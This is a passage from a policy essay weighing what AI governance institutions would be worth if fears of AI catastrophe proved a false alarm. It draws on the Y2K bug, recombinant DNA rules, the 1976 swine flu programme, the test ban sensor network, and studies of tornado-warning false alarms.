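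Winter and Bullock concede that their policies "would mostly be redundant" if AI progress reached a plateau, and Bullock (2026), a shorter statement of the case, doesn't try to persuade readers who are certain that advanced AI is hype. They therefore make the weak version of the argument, which treats the price as unimportant because so much is at stake if the danger is real. That gives little reason to fund AI governance to a donor who thinks the danger very unlikely and has other good uses for the money.

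One objection is that officials with new powers might look for excuses to use them. Winter and Bullock accept this risk, but reply that reporting and hiring give officials little power to abuse and that elected politicians can supervise them. They leave wider emergency powers out of the plan because they take government abuse seriously. Others would prefer private regulators, but Winter and Bullock answer that somebody in government would still have to license those regulators and remove the bad ones.

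### The same measures from sceptical premises

Narayanan and Kapoor arrive at a similar list without assuming that transformative AI is near. They prefer policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They don't think anyone can weigh AI policies by multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the harm it would do, since there are no similar past events to count and no precise model for calculating the probability.

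Their own programme is resilience, which they sort into four groups of policies. The first strengthens society in general, for instance by protecting the free press. The second builds the conditions for good policy, such as technical expertise in government and transparency from developers. The third contains direct defences, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They call these three "no regret" policies. The fourth, which includes open release of models, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they recommend it only cautiously.

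A policy is called "no regret" if it will help however AI develops. A stronger version of the term also requires the benefit to cover the opportunity cost. Most people who use the term in AI policy have shown only that a measure meets the weaker standard.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to look for such measures. Most work on advanced AI tries to control which abilities companies develop and who gets them. This paper covers what society can do once an ability has spread, and sorts the responses into avoiding harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. For example, a criminal might use AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving up secrets. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding staff contact details, make it less likely to succeed by training staff to spot the emails,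 and reduce the damage from a successful theft by planting false documents among the real ones.

Several defenses against AI risks would be useful even if AI had never existed. A hospital with backup power keeps running whether an AI, a human hacker or a storm cut off the electricity. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that screening synthetic DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials would hinder a bioterrorist with or without a chatbot. They explain that governments have done so little of this because resilience needs many agencies to legislate, spend and cooperate, while a president can restrict a few AI companies by decree.

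The two camps agree more than one might expect. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor joined three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. All five supported transparency, regular independent audits, stronger whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, and described such steps as "sensible in any possible future world". Since people who disagree this much about the danger want the same institutions, the case for those institutions probably doesn't depend on one side being right.

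Researchers who study policy under uncertainty give a general reason for wanting measures like these. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) warns that a policy built on one set of assumptions tends to fail, either because people can't agree on the assumptions or because the future departs from them. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) likewise argues that governments shouldn't rely on a single forecast of progress to 2030, though its proposed framework is so far untested. But a plan that does tolerably well in every future may not be the best use of the money in any of them.

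### Five institutions in two kinds of false alarm

How much value an institution keeps after a false alarm depends on the institution and on why the alarm was false. One institution discussed below is the compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which certain rules apply to a model's developer. Another is verification of an international pause, which would mean inspecting data centres and chips to check that no country was secretly training more powerful systems than a treaty allowed.

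| Institution | If AI stayed weak | If AI became powerful but safe |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Collects scams, security failures and faulty products | Helps hospitals and banks learn from one another's failures |
| Testing institutes | Find few dangerous abilities, but can expose hype and test ordinary products | Warn defenders about new hacking abilities and advise government buyers |
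| Independent audits | Check safety promises that matter little, unless auditors move to product quality | Give customers and insurers a reason to trust developers' claims |
| Compute thresholds | Put a few companies on a register that officials rarely need | Show governments who is building the largest systems |
| Verification of an international pause | Looks for a danger that nobody can create | Helps to delay a useful technology, though the inspectors' skills might serve other treaties |

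Incident reporting has the strongest case for being worth having even without a catastrophe. AI systems will fail in any future where people use them, and those failures are poorly recorded today. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the AI Incident Database draws its cases from news reports, so it contains the failures that journalists found interesting. Requiring companies to report incidents would fill some of the gaps at a low cost to them.

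The danger could prove a false alarm because AI becomes powerful but is safe, or because it stays weak. Testing institutes and auditors keep most of their value only in the first case, which is more likely. In the second, an institute would spend a lot of money testing chatbots.

Compute thresholds become less meaningful as training gets cheaper. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. Bernardi and colleagues report that training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing, and that two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

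Casper and colleagues still defend thresholds for deciding who must register, because the worst likely result is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. Their argument is reasonable, since a register costs so little that it could qualify as a no-regret measure while doing very little good. An institute with a large budget would have to do much more good to qualify.

The strong version of this argument can't justify verification of a pause. Kapoor and Narayanan compare restrictions on AI with those on nuclear weapons, which have required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Nuclear inspectors can track enriched uranium, but AI has no physical bottleneck as hard to get around. Someone who thinks the danger is likely may reasonably want a pause anyway, but it would bring little benefit if the danger proved a false alarm.

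### Whether the side benefits are worth the cost

An institute that cost $80 million a year and prevented $20 million of fraud would be useful, but it would be a bad way to spend $80 million on fighting fraud. Britain's protocol on abuse images and the new testing law are achievements, but they don't measure how much crime has been prevented. To show that the criminal misuse team is worth its opportunity cost, somebody would have to estimate how many crimes it prevents and compare that with what the police would have achieved with the same money.

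The police might well do better, for a reason Gregory Lewis gives in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*. He imagines Oliver, who thinks giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she cares more about human welfare, Oliver says the opera is best for that too. It would be an odd coincidence if he were right. Even when options that are good for one aim tend to be good for another, the best option for one is rarely the best for the other. Fast runners tend to throw well, but the fastest sprinter is not the champion discus thrower, partly because each has trained for a different event.

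A body designed to prevent extinction hires people who understand the newest AI models and concentrates on the handful of companies that make them. A body designed to reduce fraud would hire investigators and people who know how banks work, and might hardly look at the newest models. The claim that the first body is also the best answer to fraud therefore deserves suspicion.

Lewis's essay casts less doubt on modest claims. An option that is best for one aim will often be quite good for another, which is enough for the weak version to hold. It is also less surprising for one option to be best for both aims when there are few to choose from. An official who can spend a budget only on AI policy may find that an incident-reporting system is the best option available against both catastrophe and fraud. A donor who can give to any cause has far more options, and should be much more surprised to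 hear that the AI institution is the best choice on its side benefits alone.

Supporters also have a motive to find side benefits, especially when politicians lose interest in the main one. At the Paris summit in February 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he was not there to talk about AI safety. Britain gave its institute the new name and the crime team in the same month. Whittlestone recommends policies that reduce AI risk and also serve other goals, but insists that they must "genuinely" do so. Whittlestone's warning against slipping safety measures in under false pretences suggests that some people are tempted to do it.

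Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of the case for preventing an AI apocalypse and have no motive to defend it, yet they recommend incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more expertise in government. Their support is good evidence that these measures would have some value even if no catastrophe was coming. It doesn't show that the measures are worth more than other uses of the same money, because neither they nor *AI 2027*, which takes the opposing view, makes that comparison.

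The measures most sure to help in a false alarm tend to have the least to do with AI. Hospital generators and DNA screening, for example, protect against attacks whether or not the attackers use AI. But a donor who values them for that reason can fund them directly, as work on hospitals or pandemics, without first building an institution to govern AI.

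## What was left after earlier alarms passed?

AI governance is too new for us to know what its institutions would be worth after a false alarm, but older alarms offer some evidence. People feared disaster from the year 2000 computer bug, from the first experiments that joined the genes of different species, and from an influenza outbreak at an American army base in 1976. None of these disasters came, but each time people had already paid for precautions, some of which outlasted the fear. The monitoring network for the nuclear test ban is a slightly different case, because the treaty never took effect but the sensors are still running.

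### The year 2000 bug

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved scarce computer memory by storing years as two digits, so 1965 became 65. Many of their programs were still running in the 1990s and would read the year 2000 as 1900. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, recalls an early sign of the problem in 1992, when an infant class in the American town of Winona invited 104-year-old Mary Bandar to join its four-year-olds because her birth year was stored as "88".

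The Y2K bug could strike thousands of systems at the same midnight, whereas ordinary bugs strike one at a time. People feared that each failure would set off others until power, water and banking stopped. They worried most about embedded systems, the small computers inside lifts, pipelines and factory machinery. There were billions of these, and few owners knew which ones tracked the date.

Companies and governments spent the second half of the 1990s listing their computers, searching programs for dates, and repairing or replacing whatever failed a test. The thorough repair was to store all four digits of the year everywhere. A cheaper one, called windowing, kept two digits and made the program read 00 to 19, for example, as 2000 to 2019, which postponed the problem to 2020. Many organisations also planned how to work by hand if the computers failed. Governments set up public bodies, including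 a presidential council and a crisis centre in Washington, and an International Y2K Cooperation Center under the United Nations.

The US Commerce Department estimated that the United States spent about $100 billion on the Year 2000 problem, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). The consultancy Gartner suggested $150 billion to $225 billion for the United States. The market researcher IDC suggested $134 billion for the United States and $320 billion worldwide, and a Newsweek journalist put the world total at $500 billion. Even the lowest of these estimates, the Commerce Department's, averages about $20 billion a year from 1995 to 1999. Without adjusting for inflation, that is 14 times the high estimate of what governments, donors and companies now spend each year on AI governance.

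Not all of this was extra spending. Much of it came out of existing computer budgets, and the Commerce Department pointed out that some firms were buying early what they would have bought eventually. A firm that replaces a machine two years early loses two years' use of the money, which is much less than the price of the machine.

Very little broke on January 1, 2000. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250, as if one film had been rented for a hundred years. A faulty repair kept the Pentagon from processing satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. In the worst harm that Thomas describes, a computer system in nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages from January onward, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong test results. The error was discovered only after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome.

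### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

Thomas, who led the accounting firm Deloitte's international work on the Y2K bug, argues that the worst didn't happen largely because people found and fixed the faults. Tests from the time partly support him. In 1998, a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers to January 1, 2000, and they shut the reactor down. When Chrysler ran the same test at an assembly plant, the security system let nobody in or out.

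But designers usually want a reactor to shut down when a computer malfunctions. Dangerous faults were also rare. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found about three with date problems. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips to fail, according to the Senate committee. By the last quarter of 1999, testing had brought the estimate down to 0.001%.

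Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money was wasted. Quiggin, an Australian economist who had written sceptical newspaper columns before 2000, relies mainly on evidence from countries that did little. Italy's official body for the bug first met in February 1999, and Eastern Europe almost ignored the problem. Neither had serious failures. He thinks most organisations should have chosen "fix on failure", protecting a few essential systems in advance and repairing the rest if they broke. Most small businesses seem to have done roughly that, with few noticeable problems.

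Some defenders reply that these countries had less technology that could fail. Accountancy Age's *World has massively overspent on millennium bug ‘hype tax’, claim researchers* reports that IDC used Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam to help estimate that the world had overspent by $66 billion to $76 billion. Basil Logan, the chairman of New Zealand's readiness commission, called this flawed logic because such economies depended much less on technology, Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald. The reply is fair for Vietnam but weak for Italy, which had plenty of computers. Quiggin adds that the bug should have been worst in countries with the oldest systems.

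A better reply is that a country could save a lot by waiting only if others went first, because the early starters helped the late ones. Repairing a line of business software cost $1 to $2 in 1996, and automated tools later cut that to a few pennies. Cult Education Institute's *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, a reposted news article, describes how Motorola helped its Asian suppliers find faults and paid overtime for staff who supported paging and radio networks in Italy. An American company therefore paid for some of the work behind Italy's quiet New Year.

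Italy also made preparations. Thomas quotes 1999 spending per telephone line, a stand-in for the number of digital systems, which nobody had counted. The United States spent about $195 per line, Italy $97 and Venezuela $38. But these figures make Italy look more diligent than it was, because they leave out earlier years. By IDC's estimates, the United States spent $34 billion in 1999 and $134 billion in all, so it had spent about three quarters of its total before Italy's official body first met.

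The same numbers show that Quiggin's advice could have saved only part of the spending. He says the evidence for fixing systems only when they failed was sufficient early in 1999 and decisive by the middle of the year, because many organisations had by then moved their accounts into fiscal 2000 without any critical failure. If every American organisation had stopped work in January 1999, the country would have saved about a quarter of its total spending. IDC's estimate of waste is similar, at between a fifth and a quarter of its total for world spending.

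Without the repairs, the bug would probably have caused a lot of expensive trouble, but not the collapse people feared. The alarm was partly false, and perhaps a quarter of the money was wasted. The Senate committee judged the whole effort justified by what people knew in 1998, but it had spent two years urging organisations to make that effort.

Governments made little attempt to learn more about Y2K afterward. Australia's 17-page report on an estimated A$12 billion of national spending did not compare costs and benefits. A case study of the US Air Force, published by the National Academies, notes how little analysis anyone did after January 2000.

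Quiggin attributes the Y2K overspending to incentives. A manager who proposed fixing systems only when they failed would have earned modest credit if it went well and faced blame, or a lawsuit, if it didn't. Checking everything was safe either way, since a quiet New Year would look like proof that the checking had worked.

### What the year 2000 money left behind

Many organisations came out of the 1990s with newer computers and a better idea of what systems they had. The US Postal Service rebuilt its information systems, and other organisations documented theirs for the first time. Anderson, Banker and Ravindran (2006), in *Value Implications of Investments in Information Technology*, tested whether such spending benefited shareholders. Among large American companies, those that spent more on fixing the Y2K bug had higher market values on average, particularly in industries that computers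 were transforming. This counts against the idea that the money produced nothing of value, but it doesn't prove that the spending raised the companies' market values, because companies with good prospects may have spent more on everything.

The best-known benefit of the Y2K preparations came twenty months after the date change, following the attacks of September 11, 2001. In *September 11, the Federal Reserve, and the Financial System* (2003), Ferguson, then vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, credits the preparations with helping American finance withstand the crisis. MIT News' *Y2K readiness helped NYC on 9/11* reports that Rae Zimmerman, a New York University professor, credited them with the quick recovery of the city's computing systems. Computerworld New Zealand's *Y2K plans aided recovery* reports that Wall Street had spent $5 billion on the bug and that the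 technology chief at Nasdaq's parent company was glad to have rehearsed a disaster.

None of them measured the effect. Ferguson mentions the preparations in one sentence of a speech mostly about other tools, such as the $46 billion the Federal Reserve lent to banks on September 12. A bank could also have bought a backup office and a continuity plan without checking millions of lines of code for dates, probably for much less than it spent on the bug.

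General disaster planning was the best use of some of the year 2000 money, but without the bug, companies might never have spent the money that way. John McCarthy, a former deputy director of the Washington crisis centre, told Computerworld that if he had asked any company to pay for a plan against two planes hitting its building, it would have said no thanks.

The public bodies left much less behind. The Senate committee disbanded on February 29, 2000, and the international centre was due to close the next day, although the committee thought a similar centre would help with later computer problems. News On 6's *Y2K Hubbub Largely Forgotten* (2000) reports that by December the $50 million crisis centre housed George W. Bush's transition team. Most of what lasted belonged to companies and agencies that had their own reasons to keep it.

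### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the experiments that looked most dangerous, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. The voluntary moratorium lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead under precautions that matched the estimated risk. These included physical precautions,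 such as sealed laboratories, and biological ones, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of the research, turned these ideas into guidelines for its grant recipients in June 1976. The guidelines banned a few experiments and required institutions to have biosafety committees. A national Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which NIH had set up in 1974, advised on the rules and difficult cases.

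Special laboratories were expensive, but the lost time mattered more. The moratorium and the rules probably delayed research by two or three years at most, and part of that delay was avoidable. The 1976 guidelines lacked a good process for revising them, so a proposal to relax them could look like an attempt to break them. A health secretary who favoured regulation, and members of Congress who seemed ready to create a new agency, may have slowed revisions further.

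Evidence quickly built up that the danger was small. Researchers found that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived badly in the human gut. In one set of experiments, they put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them, and the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH began to relax the guidelines at the end of the 1970s, then relaxed them much further in the early 1980s. Other industrial countries did much the same. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by altered bacteria.

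The feared epidemics never came, even after laboratories went on to do vastly more of these experiments under much lighter rules, so the precautions are unlikely to explain their absence. The alarm was false for most of the work that the moratorium and the guidelines had delayed.

The committee continued after the alarm passed by turning in the 1980s to gene therapy, which treats disease by putting genes into a patient's cells. It reviewed the first approved treatment trial before it began in 1990. The committee debated proposals in public, whereas the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, had to keep most of what companies told it confidential.

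The NIH committee and the FDA came to do much of the same work. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) records a proposal to abolish the committee and give up NIH's approval powers. The committee stayed on as an adviser, and in 1997 the FDA became the only body that approved trials, according to a timeline in the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014).

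Two years later Jesse Gelsinger, who was 18, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The committee had reviewed that trial in public in 1995 and hadn't prevented his death, but it did give the government a place to examine openly what had gone wrong. Later investigations also found that researchers elsewhere had failed to report hundreds of serious problems to NIH.

In 2019, NIH stopped reviewing individual gene therapy trials, renamed the committee and broadened its role to that of a public forum on new biotechnologies. NIH (2019) explains that the old system had come to duplicate the work of the FDA and local committees, a burden no other clinical research faced. The committee had been useful for decades after the original fear faded, but for some of that time it also made researchers do the same paperwork twice.

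### The 1976 swine flu programme

Early in 1976 an influenza virus from pigs spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. Blood tests suggested that about 230 soldiers had caught it. The virus appeared to be related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, in which about 675,000 Americans died. *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* (2006) describes how the memory of 1918 weighed heavily on the officials who had to respond.

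David Sencer, the head of the federal Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole country. President Gerald Ford announced the programme in March, and Congress provided $135 million (nearly $800 million in today's money), mostly to buy vaccine. Other governments generally waited to see whether the virus would turn up anywhere else.

The programme ran into trouble before anyone was vaccinated. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* mentions a batch of vaccine against the wrong strain and a fight over who would be liable for injuries. Insurers wouldn't cover the manufacturers, so Congress made the federal government liable for claims. Soon after vaccination began in October, several elderly people in Pittsburgh died after their injections. The deaths were probably a coincidence, but some states suspended their clinics.

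Even so, clinics vaccinated more than 40 million people in about ten weeks, roughly a fifth of the population. Doctors then began reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Officials halted the programme on December 16. The vaccine appears to have caused about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or some 400 cases. More than two dozen people who developed the syndrome after vaccination died. An expert committee reviewed the evidence again in 2003 and concluded that it favoured a causal link.

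No swine flu pandemic came. About four fifths of Americans and almost everyone in other countries were unvaccinated, and the virus didn't spread among them either, so the vaccine can't explain why there was no pandemic. The evidence for a false alarm is clearer here than for the year 2000 bug or recombinant DNA.

The next health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked for an outside study of the decisions, and the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (1978) published it. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who wrote the study, found that experts had been overconfident on thin evidence and that officials had decided more than they needed to. In March 1976 officials had to decide whether to make a vaccine, but not yet whether to inject it into everybody. They could have stored it and settled in advance what evidence they would need to start the injections. A stockpile would have saved little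 money, because most of the budget went on the vaccine itself, but it would have spared about 400 people a serious illness.

In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) defend the decision they helped to make and carry out, arguing that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake. This is a good defence of making the vaccine but a weaker one of using it in October, when eight months of surveillance had found no spread beyond Fort Dix.

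The vaccine itself had almost no other use, and the programme's most useful legacy was what health officials learned from it. When a different swine flu spread around the world in 2009, the American government ordered vaccine first and decided later how to use it. Officials also watched closely for Guillain-Barré syndrome, and found at most a few extra cases per million people vaccinated. But these lessons came from a careful study of the failure, and a government can't count on them when it decides to build something.

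### The test ban's sensors

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996. It can't take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and several, including the United States, China and India, have not. An organisation in Vienna has nevertheless built a network of about 300 monitoring stations, which costs its member states more than $100 million a year to run. Some stations pick up vibrations from explosions through the ground, the oceans and the air, and others test the air for radioactive particles.

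The instruments that detect nuclear tests also detect undersea earthquakes. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami killed more than 200,000 people, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization began sending data from its monitoring network to tsunami warning centres, and centres in many countries now use it. These centres also have other sensors, so their warnings are only partly due to the network, and nobody would have built it at this cost for tsunamis alone.

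The nuclear test ban never came into force, but the sensor network built for it gained a second set of users. The case is only a partial parallel to a false alarm, because the danger of nuclear testing was real. North Korea carried out six tests between 2006 and 2017, and the network detected them all.

### Why some of it lasted

| Case | Main cost | Was the alarm false? | What remained | What was lost |
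|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 bug | At least $100 billion in the United States | In part | Newer computers, inventories, continuity plans | Perhaps a quarter of the money, and most of the public bodies |
| Recombinant DNA | Two or three years of research at most | Yes, for most experiments | Local biosafety committees, and a public forum that moved to gene therapy | Time, then and later through duplicate reviews |
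| Swine flu, 1976 | $135 million and about 400 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome | Yes | Lessons that officials used in 2009 | The vaccine, and the health of those it harmed |
| Test ban network | More than $100 million a year | No | Sensors that detect tests and help with tsunami warnings | Inspections on the ground, which need the treaty to be in force |

Precautions that could address only one danger lost their value when that danger didn't appear. The Fort Dix vaccine is the clearest example. Thomas gives another from the year 2000 bug, when some suppliers tried to get customers to replace equipment by refusing to certify it, though they knew it had never contained a clock. Backup offices and hospital generators were useful against other dangers too.

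To outlast an alarm, an organization or plan had to be generally useful, and someone had to want it and be able to pay for it. The International Y2K Cooperation Center had no such backer after January 1, 2000. Banks kept their continuity plans because they still had businesses to protect. The DNA committee had NIH's support and a new field that needed public discussion.

The cases also differ in how people responded to new evidence. NIH loosened its rules as experimental results came in, though more slowly than it could have, so the cost of the DNA alarm stopped growing. Work on the year 2000 bug continued through 1999 while the expected failure rate of chips fell more than a thousandfold. The swine flu programme went ahead for months without a new outbreak, and stopped only when the vaccine seemed to be hurting people.

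Among the AI institutions, incident reporting looks most like the continuity plans, because ordinary users of AI have their own reasons to want it. A testing institute is closer to the DNA committee. It could do good work for decades if it found new subjects, but it could also end up repeating what other regulators already do. Inspectors for an international pause would be more like the vaccine makers, although other people might use some of their instruments, as happened with the test ban's.

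Earlier alarms left some lasting benefits, but nobody has shown that these were worth as much as the best other use of the money. Some companies may have earned back what they spent on the year 2000 bug, and the DNA committee cost so little that its later work alone may have justified it. The swine flu programme's benefits were plainly worth less than the best alternative. This record fits the weak version of the argument for AI governance, in which side benefits reduce the loss from a false alarm but don't remove it.

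### How far these cases can guide AI policy

Four cases are too few to show how often alarms leave something useful behind. These four are also famous partly because of what happened afterwards. An alarm that produced only a committee and some reports in 1985 is hard to find today, so the well-known cases probably make what alarms leave behind look more useful than it usually is. Much of the testimony also comes from people who ran the programmes.

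AI differs from all four in important ways. The Y2K bug had a known cause and a fixed date, and an engineer could find out what a machine would do on that date by setting its clock forward. Nobody can run that test on an AI system that doesn't exist yet. Unlike AI, the bug also didn't become more capable while people were working on it. These differences limit the comparison in the forum post *Y2K*, which presents the bug as a model of successful practice for AI alignment.

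It will also be harder to tell afterwards whether an AI alarm was false. Researchers could judge the earlier alarms because many people and organizations had gone with little protection: Italian companies before 1999, laboratories after NIH relaxed its rules, and Americans who never had the vaccine. With AI there may be no such group, because a few companies build the most advanced systems and sell them all over the world. If British testers persuade one of those companies to fix a dangerous model, people in countries that spend nothing on AI governance are safer too, so those countries can't serve as a comparison.

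## What does a false alarm cost besides money, and can that be limited?

The earlier alarms did harm besides costing money. The 1976 vaccination programme made about 400 people seriously ill, and the rules on DNA experiments delayed research that turned out to be safe. If the AI danger proves a false alarm, people may take the next warning less seriously, and officials may have neglected harms AI was already causing. Governments might keep powers they no longer need, and patients might wait longer for treatments that AI could have helped to find.

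### Will people believe the next warning?

One worry is that false alarms make people ignore later warnings, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. The best evidence comes from American tornado warnings, because about three quarters of them are false. The National Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect. Researchers can check whether people behave differently in counties with a high false-alarm ratio, which is the share of a county's warnings that are false.

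Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied casualties from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, which is roughly the gap between an ordinary area and a fairly bad one. They controlled for the tornado's strength and how much notice people had, but they didn't observe whether anyone had ignored a siren.

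For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people after 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, usually within a month, and asked what they had done. People in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio were less likely to have protected themselves. The researchers estimated that the odds of taking any action were about 18% lower when the ratio was ten percentage points higher.

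Most of the same people thought false alarms were rare. Almost 65% rated their frequency as 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, though more than half of the warnings in most of the counties were false. Those who thought false alarms were common were no less likely to act on a warning. If false alarms do lead people to ignore warnings, it isn't clear how, since most people don't seem to notice how common they are. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about their result, and only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part.

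A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect in an online survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States in the summer of 2016. A county's actual false alarm ratio didn't predict whether people had taken protective action, and those who thought false alarms were frequent were more likely to have taken it. But the survey wasn't conducted after particular storms, so people may have remembered what they did less accurately.

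Most earlier research on hurricanes and floods also found no cry-wolf effect. The casualty figures are hard to dismiss, so false alarms probably do some damage, but the evidence is weaker than the fable's popularity suggests.

Staying silent is also risky. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that missed tornadoes, as well as false alarms, lowered people's trust in the weather service. Forecasters can't just drop the false warnings and keep the true ones. As they issued fewer false alarms, they also missed more storms and gave shorter notice, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

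A false alarm about AI could do less damage than a false tornado warning because people may never agree that it was false. A family finds out within hours whether a tornado warning was right, but the AI warning has no end date. But it could also do more damage, because the 2023 statement on extinction put AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. If the AI warning comes to look foolish, warnings about the other two might lose credibility as well. The tornado studies didn't test whether false alarms about one danger weaken warnings about another.

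How people warn may matter as much as how often they do it. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning that didn't come true and 35% described a warning without good cause, with some of the second group mentioning lies. Scientists who publish their reasons and say there is a 10% chance of disaster have a good defence if nothing happens, unlike those who say disaster is certain.

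### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that making extinction from AI a global priority would draw attention away from AI's effects on workers and privacy, its biased decisions, climate change and pandemics. Three of them are academics in Montreal, and Agüera y Arcas is a vice-president at Google. They reason that governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can study only so many risks, and people take cues from one another about what deserves concern.

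They also think rules written for a superintelligence may suit present problems badly. For example, limiting the open release of models might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but it could also make AI less transparent and help monopolies. They would still fund some research on the risk of extinction from AI, and object only to ranking that risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, has warned that talk of new legal regimes shouldn't distract from enforcing the laws that already cover AI (quoted in Lind, 2026, *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*).

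Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct a version of the argument that is common in the press:

1. Talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, helps companies steer discussion toward future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
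3. So it distracts from the harm AI does today.

They find little evidence that talk of extinction causes these things. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while people were debating extinction, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the debate more simply. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. Many academics and others with no company to promote signed the 2023 statement alongside the executives.

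Uuk works for a group that campaigns on AI's dangers, but these objections to the press version are fair. They don't address Richards and his co-authors' simpler point about limited time. A legislature could neglect present harms even without any hype.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract the public from AI's present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated possible effects of AI.

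As intended, the headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group.

| Rating of present harms | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
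| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, only one of these seven changes was statistically significant, an increase of 0.18 in February. The drop of 0.42 in May narrowly missed significance, so it deserves some weight, but the June experiment was larger, used the same question and found no drop. In all groups, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than extinction.

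This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public complacent about bias or job losses. But survey participants can easily worry about two things at once, whereas a legislative committee with time for one AI bill has to choose. The experiments didn't measure budgets, legislators' time or the effects of years of coverage. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

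The public may not be very interested in extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about it have failed to mobilise people for long, and that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern. If so, officials and donors are more likely than voters to be distracted. The EU's AI Act suggests that legislators can deal with both kinds of risk in one law, since its heaviest duties concern ordinary uses such as biometric identification. But we can't tell from the Act what else legislators would have done with the time they spent on loss of control.

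### Will the powers outlast the danger?

Agencies rarely ask to be closed, so critics fear that one built to prevent an AI catastrophe would keep operating after a false alarm, find new things to regulate and make life harder for small companies.

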